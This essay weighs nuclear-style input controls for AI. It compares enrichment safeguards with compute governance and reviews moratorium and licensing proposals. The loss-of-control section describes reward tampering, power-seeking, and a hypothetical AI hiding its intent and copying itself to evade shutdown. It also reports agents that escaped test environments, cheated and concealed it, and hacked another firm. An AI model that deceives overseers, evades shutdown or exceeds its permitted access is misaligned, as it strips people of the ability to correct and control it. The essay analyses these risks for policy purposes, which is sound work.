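# Whether AI should be controlled like nuclear weapons, and what evidence would justify it

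## How nuclear materials are controlled, and what AI is made from

Nuclear-style control of artificial intelligence (AI) is the proposal that governments should restrict and track the things needed to build advanced AI, above all its specialised chips, much as they restrict and track fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction in a nuclear weapon. This is a form of input control, in which the state monitors the ingredients as well as the finished product. The proposal rests on the claims that advanced AI endangers humanity on the scale that nuclear weapons do, and that AI has an ingredient which governments could keep from people who should not have it, as they have tried to do with fissile material.

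The first claim is usually that AI is an existential threat, meaning that it could kill all of humanity or permanently end humanity's control over its own future. A war or an engineered disease that killed a billion people would not be existential if the survivors rebuilt. Losing the ability to direct, correct or stop AI systems would be existential if people never regained it, even if nobody died at first. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues for the means to pause AI development, and the dangers it lists range from mass disinformation and cyberattacks to a permanent loss of human control. Only the last of these is existential. Evidence that AI could help someone carry out a terrible attack may therefore be enough to justify strict rules, but it does not show that AI is an existential threat.

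### From ore to weapon

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope (variant of the element) that sustains the chain reaction in a uranium weapon. About 99.3% is uranium-238, which is unsuitable for a bomb. Mines and ore-processing plants ship uranium as a concentrated oxide called yellowcake. Conversion plants turn the yellowcake into a gas, and enrichment plants feed the gas through rows of centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the slightly lighter uranium-235 from the rest. Each pass raises the share of uranium-235 a little. Most power reactors need only a few per cent, while weapon designers prefer around 90%. The *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the inspectorate that checks on nuclear material worldwide, classifies uranium enriched to 20% or more as highly enriched and as material for direct use in a weapon.

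A second route uses plutonium. It occurs in nature only in traces, so states make it in reactors, where uranium-238 captures neutrons and decays into plutonium-239. The plutonium remains in the intensely radioactive spent fuel until a reprocessing plant separates it chemically. On either route, the last steps are to turn the material into metal, shape it and assemble it with the explosives and electronics that set it off.

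Governments focus on controlling fissile material because nothing can replace it. *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024* (Friess, Kütt and colleagues) notes that every type of nuclear explosive needs it, from the first fission bombs to modern thermonuclear weapons. Knowing how to design a bomb helps a state much less. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the fullest published comparison of AI's ingredients with uranium, cites historical cases to show that design information was often not enough to produce a weapon.

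The IAEA's estimates of "conversion time" show how much of the distance the material covers. They give the time a state would need to turn what it holds into finished metal parts for a weapon, assuming that it has already built and tested everything else:

| What the state holds | Time to finished metal parts |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, already metal | 7 to 10 days |
| The same materials as oxides or other unirradiated compounds | 1 to 3 weeks |
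| The same materials inside spent fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 3 to 12 months |

Once a rival has highly enriched uranium or plutonium metal, a government has about a week left to stop it from making a bomb. Controls therefore have to apply earlier, at the plants that enrich uranium and those that reprocess spent fuel to extract plutonium.

### The treaty, the inspectors and the export lists

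The legal basis for controlling nuclear materials is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which has 191 parties by the count in Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Articles II and III require each state without nuclear weapons not to receive or make them, and to accept safeguards, meaning accounting, inspection and monitoring by the IAEA (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). In return, according to Kamel (2024), *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, the nuclear-armed parties share the peaceful benefits of the technology and undertake not to spread its military uses. Diplomats call this the "grand bargain". It was unequal from the start, because the treaty allows only five parties (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) to hold nuclear weapons. The treaty also commits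 its parties to work against a nuclear arms race.

Nuclear safeguards work much like a financial audit. Each state declares what nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors compare the records with what they count and measure on site. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. In 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states, kept nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras running and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Inspectors look for missing declared material, secret production at known sites, and sites that the state never declared. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies and borrowing material from another plant for the length of an inspection. The agency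 aims to make the risk of early detection high enough to deter states from cheating, but it does not promise certainty.

Under the standard agreement, full accounting begins only once uranium is pure enough for a fuel factory or an enrichment plant. Before that point, states mainly report imports and exports, and those that have accepted an additional protocol also report on their mines.

The IAEA judges how much missing nuclear material matters by the "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded", after allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of contained uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. For uranium enriched to below 20%, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, or about ten tonnes of natural uranium. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, corrects the common belief that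 this is the minimum needed for a bomb, noting that the US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg of plutonium. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and Moore describes the agency as chronically underfunded, so the threshold depends partly on money.

The threshold is also set at one bomb, which could destroy a city, a catastrophe but far from an existential one. Governments therefore accepted tight control of these materials based on a much lower standard of harm than the one advocates of AI controls often set themselves.

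How often inspectors must come also depends on the significant quantity. For highly enriched uranium, the goal is to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month. The IAEA (2025) reminded Iran of this in July 2025, when its check of the Iranian stock was overdue. The agency estimated that Iran had held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, which could contain up to about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. This kind of accounting depends on the state letting inspectors in. In June 2026, Reuters reported that Iran had still not told the agency how much of its enriched uranium had survived US and Israeli attacks, or where it was (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*).

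International safeguards do not cover all nuclear material, and they are most demanding for states without nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan accept them only on particular items, and the five recognised nuclear powers only at facilities they offer, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The world held about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM) in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026). The plutonium amounts to about 71,000 significant quantities, and a good part of both stocks is in weapons or available for them. Even of the 379 tonnes of plutonium that governments declare as civilian, only about 146 are under international safeguards, according to IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium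 and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026).

Supplier states control exports of nuclear machinery through shared lists. Since the 1970s two groups of these states, the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, have published "trigger lists" of nuclear materials and specialised equipment. A member that exports a listed item to a state without nuclear weapons must require IAEA safeguards on the nuclear material involved. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also lists dual-use goods, software and technology, which have ordinary industrial uses but could help a weapons programme. Neither group is part of the IAEA. The agency's inspectors account for nuclear material by the kilogram, while exporting governments decide who may buy the machinery.

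Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) failed in May 2026, for the third review conference in a row, to agree on a final document, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). A dispute over wording about Iran was a main cause.

### Weapons control and power licensing

Many people who want AI treated "like nuclear" have none of this in mind. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Peter Welch compared AI to nuclear power stations. He said that nobody builds a nuclear reactor without a licence, and that AI systems should need an independently tested licence too. Sam Altman, the head of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, called it "a great analogy", as Kamel recounts.

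Licensing a nuclear power station is a domestic matter between a regulator and a company that wants to operate it, and the main concern is an accident. The company submits a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the plant is acceptably safe, and the regulator approves it, refuses it or asks for changes. Non-proliferation deals with states or groups that may be hiding what they do. A regulator can approve a hundred privately owned reactors, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty aims to prevent anyone new from acquiring nuclear weapons.

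Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, separates domestic licensing of AI from international controls. Under domestic licensing, a developer might have to submit a safety case before training a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest level of general ability at the time. An international agency would check that countries enforce such rules, and a separate agreement would deny advanced chips to countries that do not. A person can consistently support licensing and reject the chip restrictions, which also require different evidence. To justify licensing, it is enough to show that a careless developer could do serious harm, whereas denying chips to whole countries requires showing that the technology is too dangerous for some of them to have, even if they promise to be careful.

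### What goes into an AI system

Sastry and colleagues name data, algorithms and compute as the three technical inputs to AI. Data is the text, images and other material a system learns from. Algorithms are the methods, written as software, that it uses to learn. Compute is computing power, which for advanced AI comes from specialised chips, often thousands linked together in a data centre. All three inputs depend on skilled people, and the chips need electricity. Belfield estimated in 2024 that the biggest training run feasible by 2030 would need 5 gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power plants supply.

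Developers use compute to train models and to run them. In training, a program shows the model an enormous amount of data and adjusts its weights, the numbers inside it, until its predictions improve. This can take months and produces a file of weights. Running the model, which engineers call inference, means using those weights to answer a question or do a task. One training run takes vastly more compute than one answer, but a popular model gives millions of answers, and Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that most AI compute already went into running models. A rule that covered only training would therefore miss the larger use of chips.

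The unit of account is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. A total in FLOP gives the size of a training run. FLOPS, with a capital S, means operations per second and gives the speed of the hardware, so the two differ as litres differ from litres per minute:

training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × operations per second that each chip achieves × seconds of training

A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP and computing clusters capable of 10^20 FLOP per second. A cluster at that speed, running continuously, would reach the training threshold in about eleven and a half days. Real runs take longer because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. Belfield puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) at 2 × 10^21 FLOP and that of GPT-4 (2023) at 2 × 10^25,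 ten thousand times as much.

### Where the analogy places each part

Sastry and colleagues compare the supply chains for nuclear materials and AI. Miners turn ore into yellowcake, as factories turn raw materials into chips. Enrichment then produces low- or high-grade uranium, just as training produces a model below or above some level of ability. In this comparison, chips are like uranium, an input that is hard to produce and perhaps possible to regulate.

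In a footnote they concede that this is inexact, because a chip is the place where the process happens and the material going through it is data. That gives a second mapping:

| Nuclear | AI |
|---|---|
| Uranium fed into the plant | Data |
| One centrifuge | One AI chip |
| Enrichment plant | Data centre |
| Enrichment | Training |
| Enriched uranium | Trained weights |

Chips are more like centrifuges than nuclear material. Training does not use up chips, just as enrichment does not use up centrifuges, and the owner can start another run the next day. If chips resemble centrifuges, the closest nuclear precedent for controlling them is the export list. IAEA accounting records kilograms and applies seals to track nuclear material, and the AI equivalent of the finished material is a model's weights.

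Counting is a poor way to keep track of model weights. If someone steals 25 kg of uranium-235, an inspector can discover that the stock is short, but copying a file of weights leaves the original in place. Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel to the public release of weights, which would let a person with moderate expertise skip the huge amount of computation needed for training. Anyone who steals or downloads the weights still needs chips to run the model, though far fewer than were needed to train it. How much this helps depends on whether governments can control chips in practice, which depends more on smuggling and manufacture than on analogies.

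The grade of the product is also harder to interpret for AI than for uranium. An inspector who finds uranium enriched to 90% can infer a fairly short list of uses for it, whereas a highly capable model has many uses, most of them harmless. The number of FLOP used to make a model is only a rough guide to what it can do, and it goes out of date. Kamel objects that a significant quantity of compute would keep changing, because better algorithms get more ability out of the same number of operations. By contrast, the IAEA still uses the significant quantity of 25 kg for uranium-235 that it published in its first safeguards glossary in 1980.

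## The argument for controlling AI inputs, and its theoretical basis

The argument for controlling AI chips as governments control nuclear material has five premises:

1. AI could do harm on the scale of a nuclear war, or worse.
2. The probability of that harm is high enough to matter.
3. Dangerous systems need a physical input that is scarce and excludable, meaning that governments can stop others from obtaining it.
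4. Controlling that input would lower the risk.
5. The reduction in risk is worth more than the controls cost.

If any one of these premises is false, the conclusion no longer follows. If the worst AI could do was cause an industrial accident, ordinary safety law would be enough. If the harm could be enormous but the chance of it was negligible, governments could treat AI like particle accelerators, which they allow despite stories about accidents that end the world. If a home computer could train a dangerous system, there would be no scarce input to guard. Controls might also make nobody safer, for example by driving developers to secret sites. Even controls that worked could do more harm than they prevented, through lost medical advances or new powers of surveillance.

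An argument that needs all five premises is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 33% (0.8⁵), though in practice the premises are linked. The benefit of a control is roughly the size of the harm, times its probability, times the share of the risk that the control removes. A large enough harm can therefore make up for a small probability, which is why advocates put so much weight on extinction.

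Even if AI does not threaten human survival, some chip controls could still be justified. A government can restrict chip exports for a separate reason, such as keeping a military lead over a rival.

### What "comparable to nuclear weapons" can mean

Deaths are the obvious measure. One bomb of the Hiroshima type can kill around 100,000 people, and a large nuclear war could kill billions, most of them far from any explosion. Soot from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out, and would dim the sun for years and ruin harvests, which researchers call nuclear winter. Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Nature Food*, used models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate the effects of this soot. They found that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United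 States and Russia. The explosions in the larger war would kill about 360 million people directly, and hunger would kill most of the others.

These figures depend heavily on how much soot rises, and how high. Reisner and colleagues (2018), at Los Alamos National Laboratory, simulated the fires after a smaller nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan. They found that most of the soot would stay too low to cause a nuclear winter.

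Even 5 billion deaths would leave about 3 billion survivors. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The Precipice* (2020) that New Zealand and south-eastern Australia could probably still grow food, and that their people could survive with most of their technology intact. Nuclear war may therefore not be an existential threat, in which case an existential AI catastrophe would be worse.

The strongest claims about AI depend on irreversibility. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues list wars, engineered diseases, cyberattacks and police states among the dangers of advanced AI, but concede that humanity could probably survive them. They reserve the word "irreversible" for AI systems that become capable enough to take power from people permanently. Their concern is superintelligence, meaning AI substantially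 smarter than humans at every mental task.

The comparison is less straightforward on speed. An intercontinental missile reaches its target in about half an hour. Scher and colleagues think that once AI systems can do AI research themselves, they might produce far more capable successors within months or a few years. That is slower than a missile, but a missile attack is unmistakable, whereas a government might not learn until late that a company's research had sped up this way.

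The choice of policy depends most on whether the harm crosses borders. A country can deal with purely domestic harm through its own licensing rules. It has a safety reason to care about chips in foreign data centres only if the harm could reach it from there. Soot from a nuclear war would drift around the world. Hendrycks (an AI safety researcher), Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Wang (the founder of an AI data company) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state that loses control of its AI likewise endangers every other state.

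### How training could lead to loss of control

The theoretical argument that AI could cause harm on this scale combines several claims. Training can give AI systems goals that nobody intended, and a system can reach most goals more easily if it has more resources and is not switched off. Competition discourages developers from being careful. Separately, AI gives malicious people more power.

Two Oxford researchers, Maike Osborne (Michael Osborne in the transcript) and Michael Cohen, explained much of this to British MPs in January 2023, in a hearing published as the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). Osborne told a story from Paris in 1908. A dog received steak for rescuing a child from the Seine. Soon it was rescuing children every other day, and an investigation found that it was pushing them in. The dog was rewarded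 for rescues, although people wanted fewer children in the river.

AI developers face the same problem because they do not write a system's goals line by line. They train the system until it scores well, then infer from its behaviour what it has learned. If the score is flawed, the system can learn the wrong lesson, as the dog did. Even with a good score, the system can end up with the wrong goal, because several goals may produce the same behaviour in training and different behaviour only later. Scher and colleagues add that nobody can adjust a goal by editing the weights by hand.

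This is the best-supported part of the case. Scher and colleagues cite models that exploited loopholes in their scoring or lied to users, despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* (2026), Bengio described AI agents, systems that act on their own, which had recently broken out of containment to cheat on tasks and altered their answers to hide it. Bengio is a pioneer of modern AI and co-chairs a UN scientific panel on the subject. Still, cheating on a task falls far short of pursuing a lasting goal for months across many tasks. The dog in Paris was dangerous, but people noticed what it was doing and could stop it.

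The argument that an AI agent would tend to acquire resources and avoid shutdown doesn't assume that it has a survival instinct. If an agent could end up in any of ten situations, one of which is being switched off, and its goal is equally likely to favour any of them, it will prefer to stay on in nine cases out of ten. Resources matter for a similar reason, because they keep more outcomes open. If one choice leaves 3 outcomes open and another leaves 30, the agent's favourite outcome will usually be among the 30. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proved results of this kind for a broad class of simplified environments.

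The argument's weak point is its assumption that all goals are equally likely. Developers do not pick goals at random. They select for systems that do what people ask, and they can also select for a willingness to be switched off. Some goals are also limited, so a system that only needs to book a flight by noon gains little from controlling a power station. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found that even an agent with randomly chosen desires would show only some of the predicted behaviour. It would lean towards keeping its desires and towards choices that leave more options open later. Gallow found no general lean towards gathering resources, and concluded that the result gives at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

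Cohen's version of the argument does not assume that an AI system's goals are random. Cohen told the committee that a system trained to obtain a reward could do best by seizing control of the reward, and then using all the energy it could get to protect that control. Similarly, a dog trained with treats will obey until it finds the treat cupboard, and a bear would probably take the treats by force. The argument assumes that training produces a system that aims at the reward itself. A system might instead keep the habits that earned it rewards, as a person taught good manners with sweets may stay polite after the sweets stop.

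Cohen also limited the claim to agents that make long-term plans using a learned model of the world. Systems that only predict things or imitate people would not pose the danger he described, so he recommended rules aimed at particular algorithms. A limit on chips would restrict harmless and dangerous algorithms alike. But developers have since moved towards the kind of system that worried him. Scher and colleagues point to models that carry out long software projects with growing independence.

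The system would also have to succeed against people who were trying to stop it. Stephen Metcalfe, an MP on the committee, asked why people could not simply pull the plug. Cohen answered that a system much smarter than people would avoid raising alarm while people could still shut it down, and might first copy itself to a machine that nobody knew about. The weaknesses of present systems are poor grounds for ruling this out. Osborne told the same hearing that AI was very far from human-level intelligence. For example, he said, ChatGPT could not work out how to join two pieces of paper with a sticking plaster. Less than four years later, agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments, coordinated through a message board and hacked another AI company, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

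### Competition and malicious use

Competition makes it harder for developers to decline to build a system they agree is dangerous. A company that stops alone gives up the market and removes little of the danger, because its rivals carry on. Osborne told the MPs that Google had said publicly it would reconsider how much risk it accepted when releasing AI tools, because of pressure from OpenAI. Countries face the same difficulty. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

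*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews a model by Stafford and colleagues (2022) of a race between developers who weigh the prize for winning against the risk of disaster. In the model, spending on safety could raise the total risk, because developers who felt safer released less mature systems sooner. Races between closely matched rivals were especially dangerous.

The strength of this pressure depends on what the competitors believe. Cohen asked the MPs to imagine a button on Mars marked "geopolitical dominance" that would actually kill everyone. Nobody who knew what it did would race to press it. AI developers keep racing because they disagree about the danger, or because each thinks it can avoid the disaster and gain dominance. Better evidence about the danger could therefore weaken the pressure to race, even without a treaty. Bengio rejects the companies'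 claim that they are trapped, and told the Security Council that the race results from their own choices. He added that nobody should count on them to slow down.

Malicious use is a risk even if AI systems have no unintended goals, because a system that does exactly what its user asks is dangerous if the user wants to make a biological weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI will give terrorists the skills of expert virologists and hackers, which few people have today. Scher and colleagues argue that giving defenders AI too, the usual answer to this worry, may not be enough because some attacks are much cheaper than the defences against them, possibly including attacks with biological weapons. Even where defence wins in the end, attackers may have an early advantage. For example, an AI system could learn to break into power grids before anyone has used AI to secure them all.

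This part of the case is easier to believe than permanent loss of control because it relies on human motives that already exist. It supports a more limited conclusion, since the harm would probably not be existential. Chip controls would also address this risk less completely, because a terrorist could steal a finished model instead of training one.

The parts of this argument can therefore fail separately. If critics showed that AI systems will not seek power, they would remove the main route to permanent loss of control, but malicious use could still cause harm on the scale of a nuclear war. Showing that AI gives terrorists little help would not weaken the existential case.

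### Known physics and conjecture

Critics object that the danger from AI is conjectural, unlike the danger from nuclear weapons, which follows from known physics. Soon after the discovery of fission in 1938, physicists could calculate the energy that a splitting nucleus releases, and a test in 1945 showed that the bomb worked, but there is no equation for the probability that an AI system will resist being switched off.

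Aaron Bell, another MP at the 2023 hearing, compared the fear of AI with the fear that the particle accelerator at CERN, the European physics laboratory, might end the universe. Cohen replied that academics had examined both worries closely and only the one about AI still seemed justified. That reply is incomplete because physicists also had an independent check on the accelerator. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without destroying it, and nobody has a comparable record for machines more capable than people.

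Osborne compared AI to our own species. Human intelligence transformed the Earth and drove animals such as the dodo to extinction, so he argued that a technology with the same intelligence could be as dangerous to us. The warning is fair, but it rests on a single case. Evolution shaped humans to compete for food and territory, whereas developers have at least some say in what behavior they reward in AI systems.

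A better reply is that the case for treating nuclear war as a threat to most of humanity is also partly conjecture, as it is for AI. Physicists know how much energy a bomb releases, but the estimate of 5 billion deaths comes from models of soot, harvests and food supply. Scientists can check parts of these models against volcanoes and wildfires, but nobody has tested them against a real nuclear war, and researchers at Los Alamos disagree with others about the soot.

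Nuclear weapons were once a conjecture too. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of harnessing atomic power as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark the next day and sketched the chain reaction that led to the bomb. The story shows that eminent scientists can be wrong to dismiss a danger, but it does not show that any particular warning is right. People tend to forget the warnings that came to nothing.

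Physicists could test Szilard's idea by measuring whether each fission released enough neutrons to set off more, but nobody has found a comparable quantity to measure for loss of control of AI. Cohen's version of the theory is particularly hard to test, because he expects a sufficiently capable system to behave well for as long as people can switch it off. He told the MPs that running such a system through a series of tests would therefore not help much. If good behaviour cannot count against the theory, its supporters need some other observation that could. Researchers can still test parts of the theory, such as whether today's models hide what they are doing when they have a reason to.

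Cohen's answer to the uncertainty was to prepare for the worst possibilities, because people who are unprepared when superhuman AI arrives will get no second chance. This is sensible, but taken alone it would justify expensive precautions against any disaster anyone could describe, so the argument also has to consider probability and cost.

### What an analogy can do when the technologies differ

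Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history, strategy or institutions to make recommendations about AI. They cover the early control of new technologies, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. The writers generally agree on the main differences between AI and nuclear weapons. AI is software with uses across the economy, private companies lead its development, and there is no consensus about its dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima.

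Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because most of these authors' uses of it do not require the two technologies to be alike. They borrow existing concepts from it. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, adapted mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side in a nuclear standoff dares to attack first. In their version, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, states hold back from a bid for AI dominance because rivals would sabotage it. Identifying exactly where the two standoffs differ is informative even if the differences count against the idea.

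Differences between AI and nuclear technology can also show what to avoid. Many of the works examine an "IAEA for AI", and most of those stress how hard it would be to inspect software that changes quickly and leaves no physical trace. Some authors therefore concluded that governments should monitor chips instead. Hatz adds that nuclear history makes radical proposals easier to discuss, since in the 1940s serious people proposed handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body.

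This is persuasive, but the sample probably favors people who find the analogy useful. Hatz included only works that use the nuclear domain to make recommendations about AI, and left out those that discuss the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory. People who thought the comparison worthless would have had little reason to write a work that qualified. Her review is therefore better evidence of what people who use the analogy get from it than of how often it misleads them.

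None of these uses of the nuclear analogy can establish how large or likely the danger from AI is, because that depends on facts about AI. The analogy helps with the later premises, about whether controlling an input works and what its downsides are. Even there, as Hatz notes, we have only one historical case and can't see what would have happened otherwise.

### How far the proposals go

Osborne's statement to the MPs is among the most cautious. She saw some reason for hope, because governments had regulated nuclear weapons fairly well for several decades. If everyone came to see advanced AI as comparably dangerous, she said, "perhaps we could arrive at similar frameworks for governing it." She thought the bleak scenario realistic, but she did not tell the committee that everyone already saw AI this way.

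Later in 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI went further in a blog post, *Governance of superintelligence*, which Hatz cites. They called for an international body like the IAEA to inspect and audit projects above some threshold of ability or resources such as compute, and to test whether they met safety standards. Ordinary AI products would fall below the threshold.

Hendrycks and colleagues set out three ways to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states:

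- Compute security means knowing where advanced chips are and preventing smuggling. The authors want governments to treat these chips "like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would need licences that identify each chip and its buyer, officials would visit data centres, and the chips themselves could report their location.
- Information security means protecting model weights and sensitive research from theft.
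- AI security means building safeguards into the systems, so that they refuse to help with an attack.

They choose chips because chips are physical and compute predicts ability well. Across the models they examined, the correlation between training compute and performance on standard tests was over 95%. This correlation shows that models trained with more compute tend to be better, but not that a given amount of compute will always produce the same ability.

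These measures would not stop the United States or China from building superintelligence. The authors rely on the threat of sabotage to deter rivals of that size. They expect an international moratorium to fail, arguing that militaries want the abilities it would forbid and that, without verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

The agreement by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is exactly such a moratorium. The institute is a research group that has long warned about extinction from AI, and it published the proposal in 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The limits on training are:

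| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No restriction |

These limits are strict. Belfield estimates that GPT-4 took twenty times the maximum in 2023. The authors estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times the maximum. People could keep using existing models.

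The agreement would also ban anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform about 10^15 operations per second. If a hidden cluster of 16 were busy half the time, it would reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks, but would take about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the threshold for a banned run.

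Limits on chips would not be enough, because better algorithms get the same ability from less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take only 10^22 in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need anyone's approval. Some advances are faster, and by one estimate the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed sevenfold on its own. Scher and colleagues therefore propose to ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think inspectors could enforce the ban because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

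They justify the agreement by citing a chance of extinction that many experts put at around 10%, and by noting that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against far smaller and less likely harms. The comparison with reactors is a good argument for licensing, but it does not by itself show that a worldwide halt is better than a demanding licence. They base their case for a halt on their view that nobody, including a regulator, yet knows how to make superintelligence safe. They also accept that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI, give governments powers that they could abuse, and end the US lead.

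Both groups would control AI through chips, so they disagree mostly about whether control would lower the risk. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that rivals would keep to a treaty. Scher and colleagues answer that inspectors can verify compliance, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Both plans would be less effective if a new training method needed far fewer chips. Scher and colleagues say their plan would probably work if governments adopted it soon, but that delay could make it unworkable.

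### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council held its first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France called the meeting, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment with the start of the atomic age. According to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), he said the world must now regulate AI as it had regulated the atom.

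Bengio said that frontier AI should need licences, "like other critical technologies; medicine, aviation, and nuclear energy", and that developers should have to carry liability insurance. Before training a system, and again before releasing it, developers would have to show independent experts that it was safe. Nuclear power stations are regulated in this way, with the burden of proof on the operator. Bengio did not ask for controls on chips, but he did want international agreements to support these rules, because he believes no country can contain the danger alone.

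The heads of two leading AI companies agreed that the danger was serious. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that badly managed AI could be a risk to all of humanity. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that he suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what AI systems can do, and said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. Both men run companies that compete to build such systems, so they know the technology well and were inviting limits on their own business. But common standards can also suit large companies that can afford to meet them.

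The United States rejected new international controls. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said worries about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it with a new global structure. A year earlier, he had told the Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The day before the 2026 meeting, President Trump told the General Assembly that the country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

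China is more open to international oversight, but only within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called AI "a shared asset for all humanity" and wanted technology companies to accept public regulation, The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reported. He also warned against "digital hegemony" and blocs that force other countries to take sides, and urged countries to promote open-source models. Support for UN oversight is therefore not the same as support for nuclear-style control. Denying chips to some countries would look to China much like the hegemony Fu described, and openly released models are hard to control because anyone can copy their weights.

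Shang and Tan (2026) report in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (in Chinese) that Russia's deputy ambassador said people must keep control of AI but each state should decide on its own controls. The United States, China and Russia can each veto a UN Security Council resolution, and the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose needs the United States and China as founders. Around the time of the Council's meeting, those two countries reached a much narrower deal on AI incidents, which the Center on International Cooperation lists among the week's main developments.

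## What evidence led governments to control nuclear materials

The effort to regulate nuclear technology, which France's foreign minister cited as a model for AI, took almost thirty years. Scientists discovered fission in December 1938, and governments did not agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1968. In between, governments tried secrecy, a monopoly on ore, domestic law, and a plan for an international body to own the dangerous parts of the industry, and they had different evidence each time.

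Opponents of nuclear-style control for AI often argue that nuclear policy rested on proof of danger. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) says that nuclear weapons posed a "known, quantifiable existential risk" from early on, as the bombings of 1945 demonstrated, and that there is no "hard scientific evidence" of such a risk from AI. Some people go further and claim that governments will never accept strict international control of a technology until it has caused a disaster. The history of the bomb partly supports that claim, but less than it first seems to.

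### Szilard's attempts at secrecy

Leo Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934, before anyone knew whether it would work, and gave the patent to the British Admiralty in 1936 to keep it secret. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) finds that this had almost no effect, because the patent played no part in Britain's later decision to pursue a bomb.

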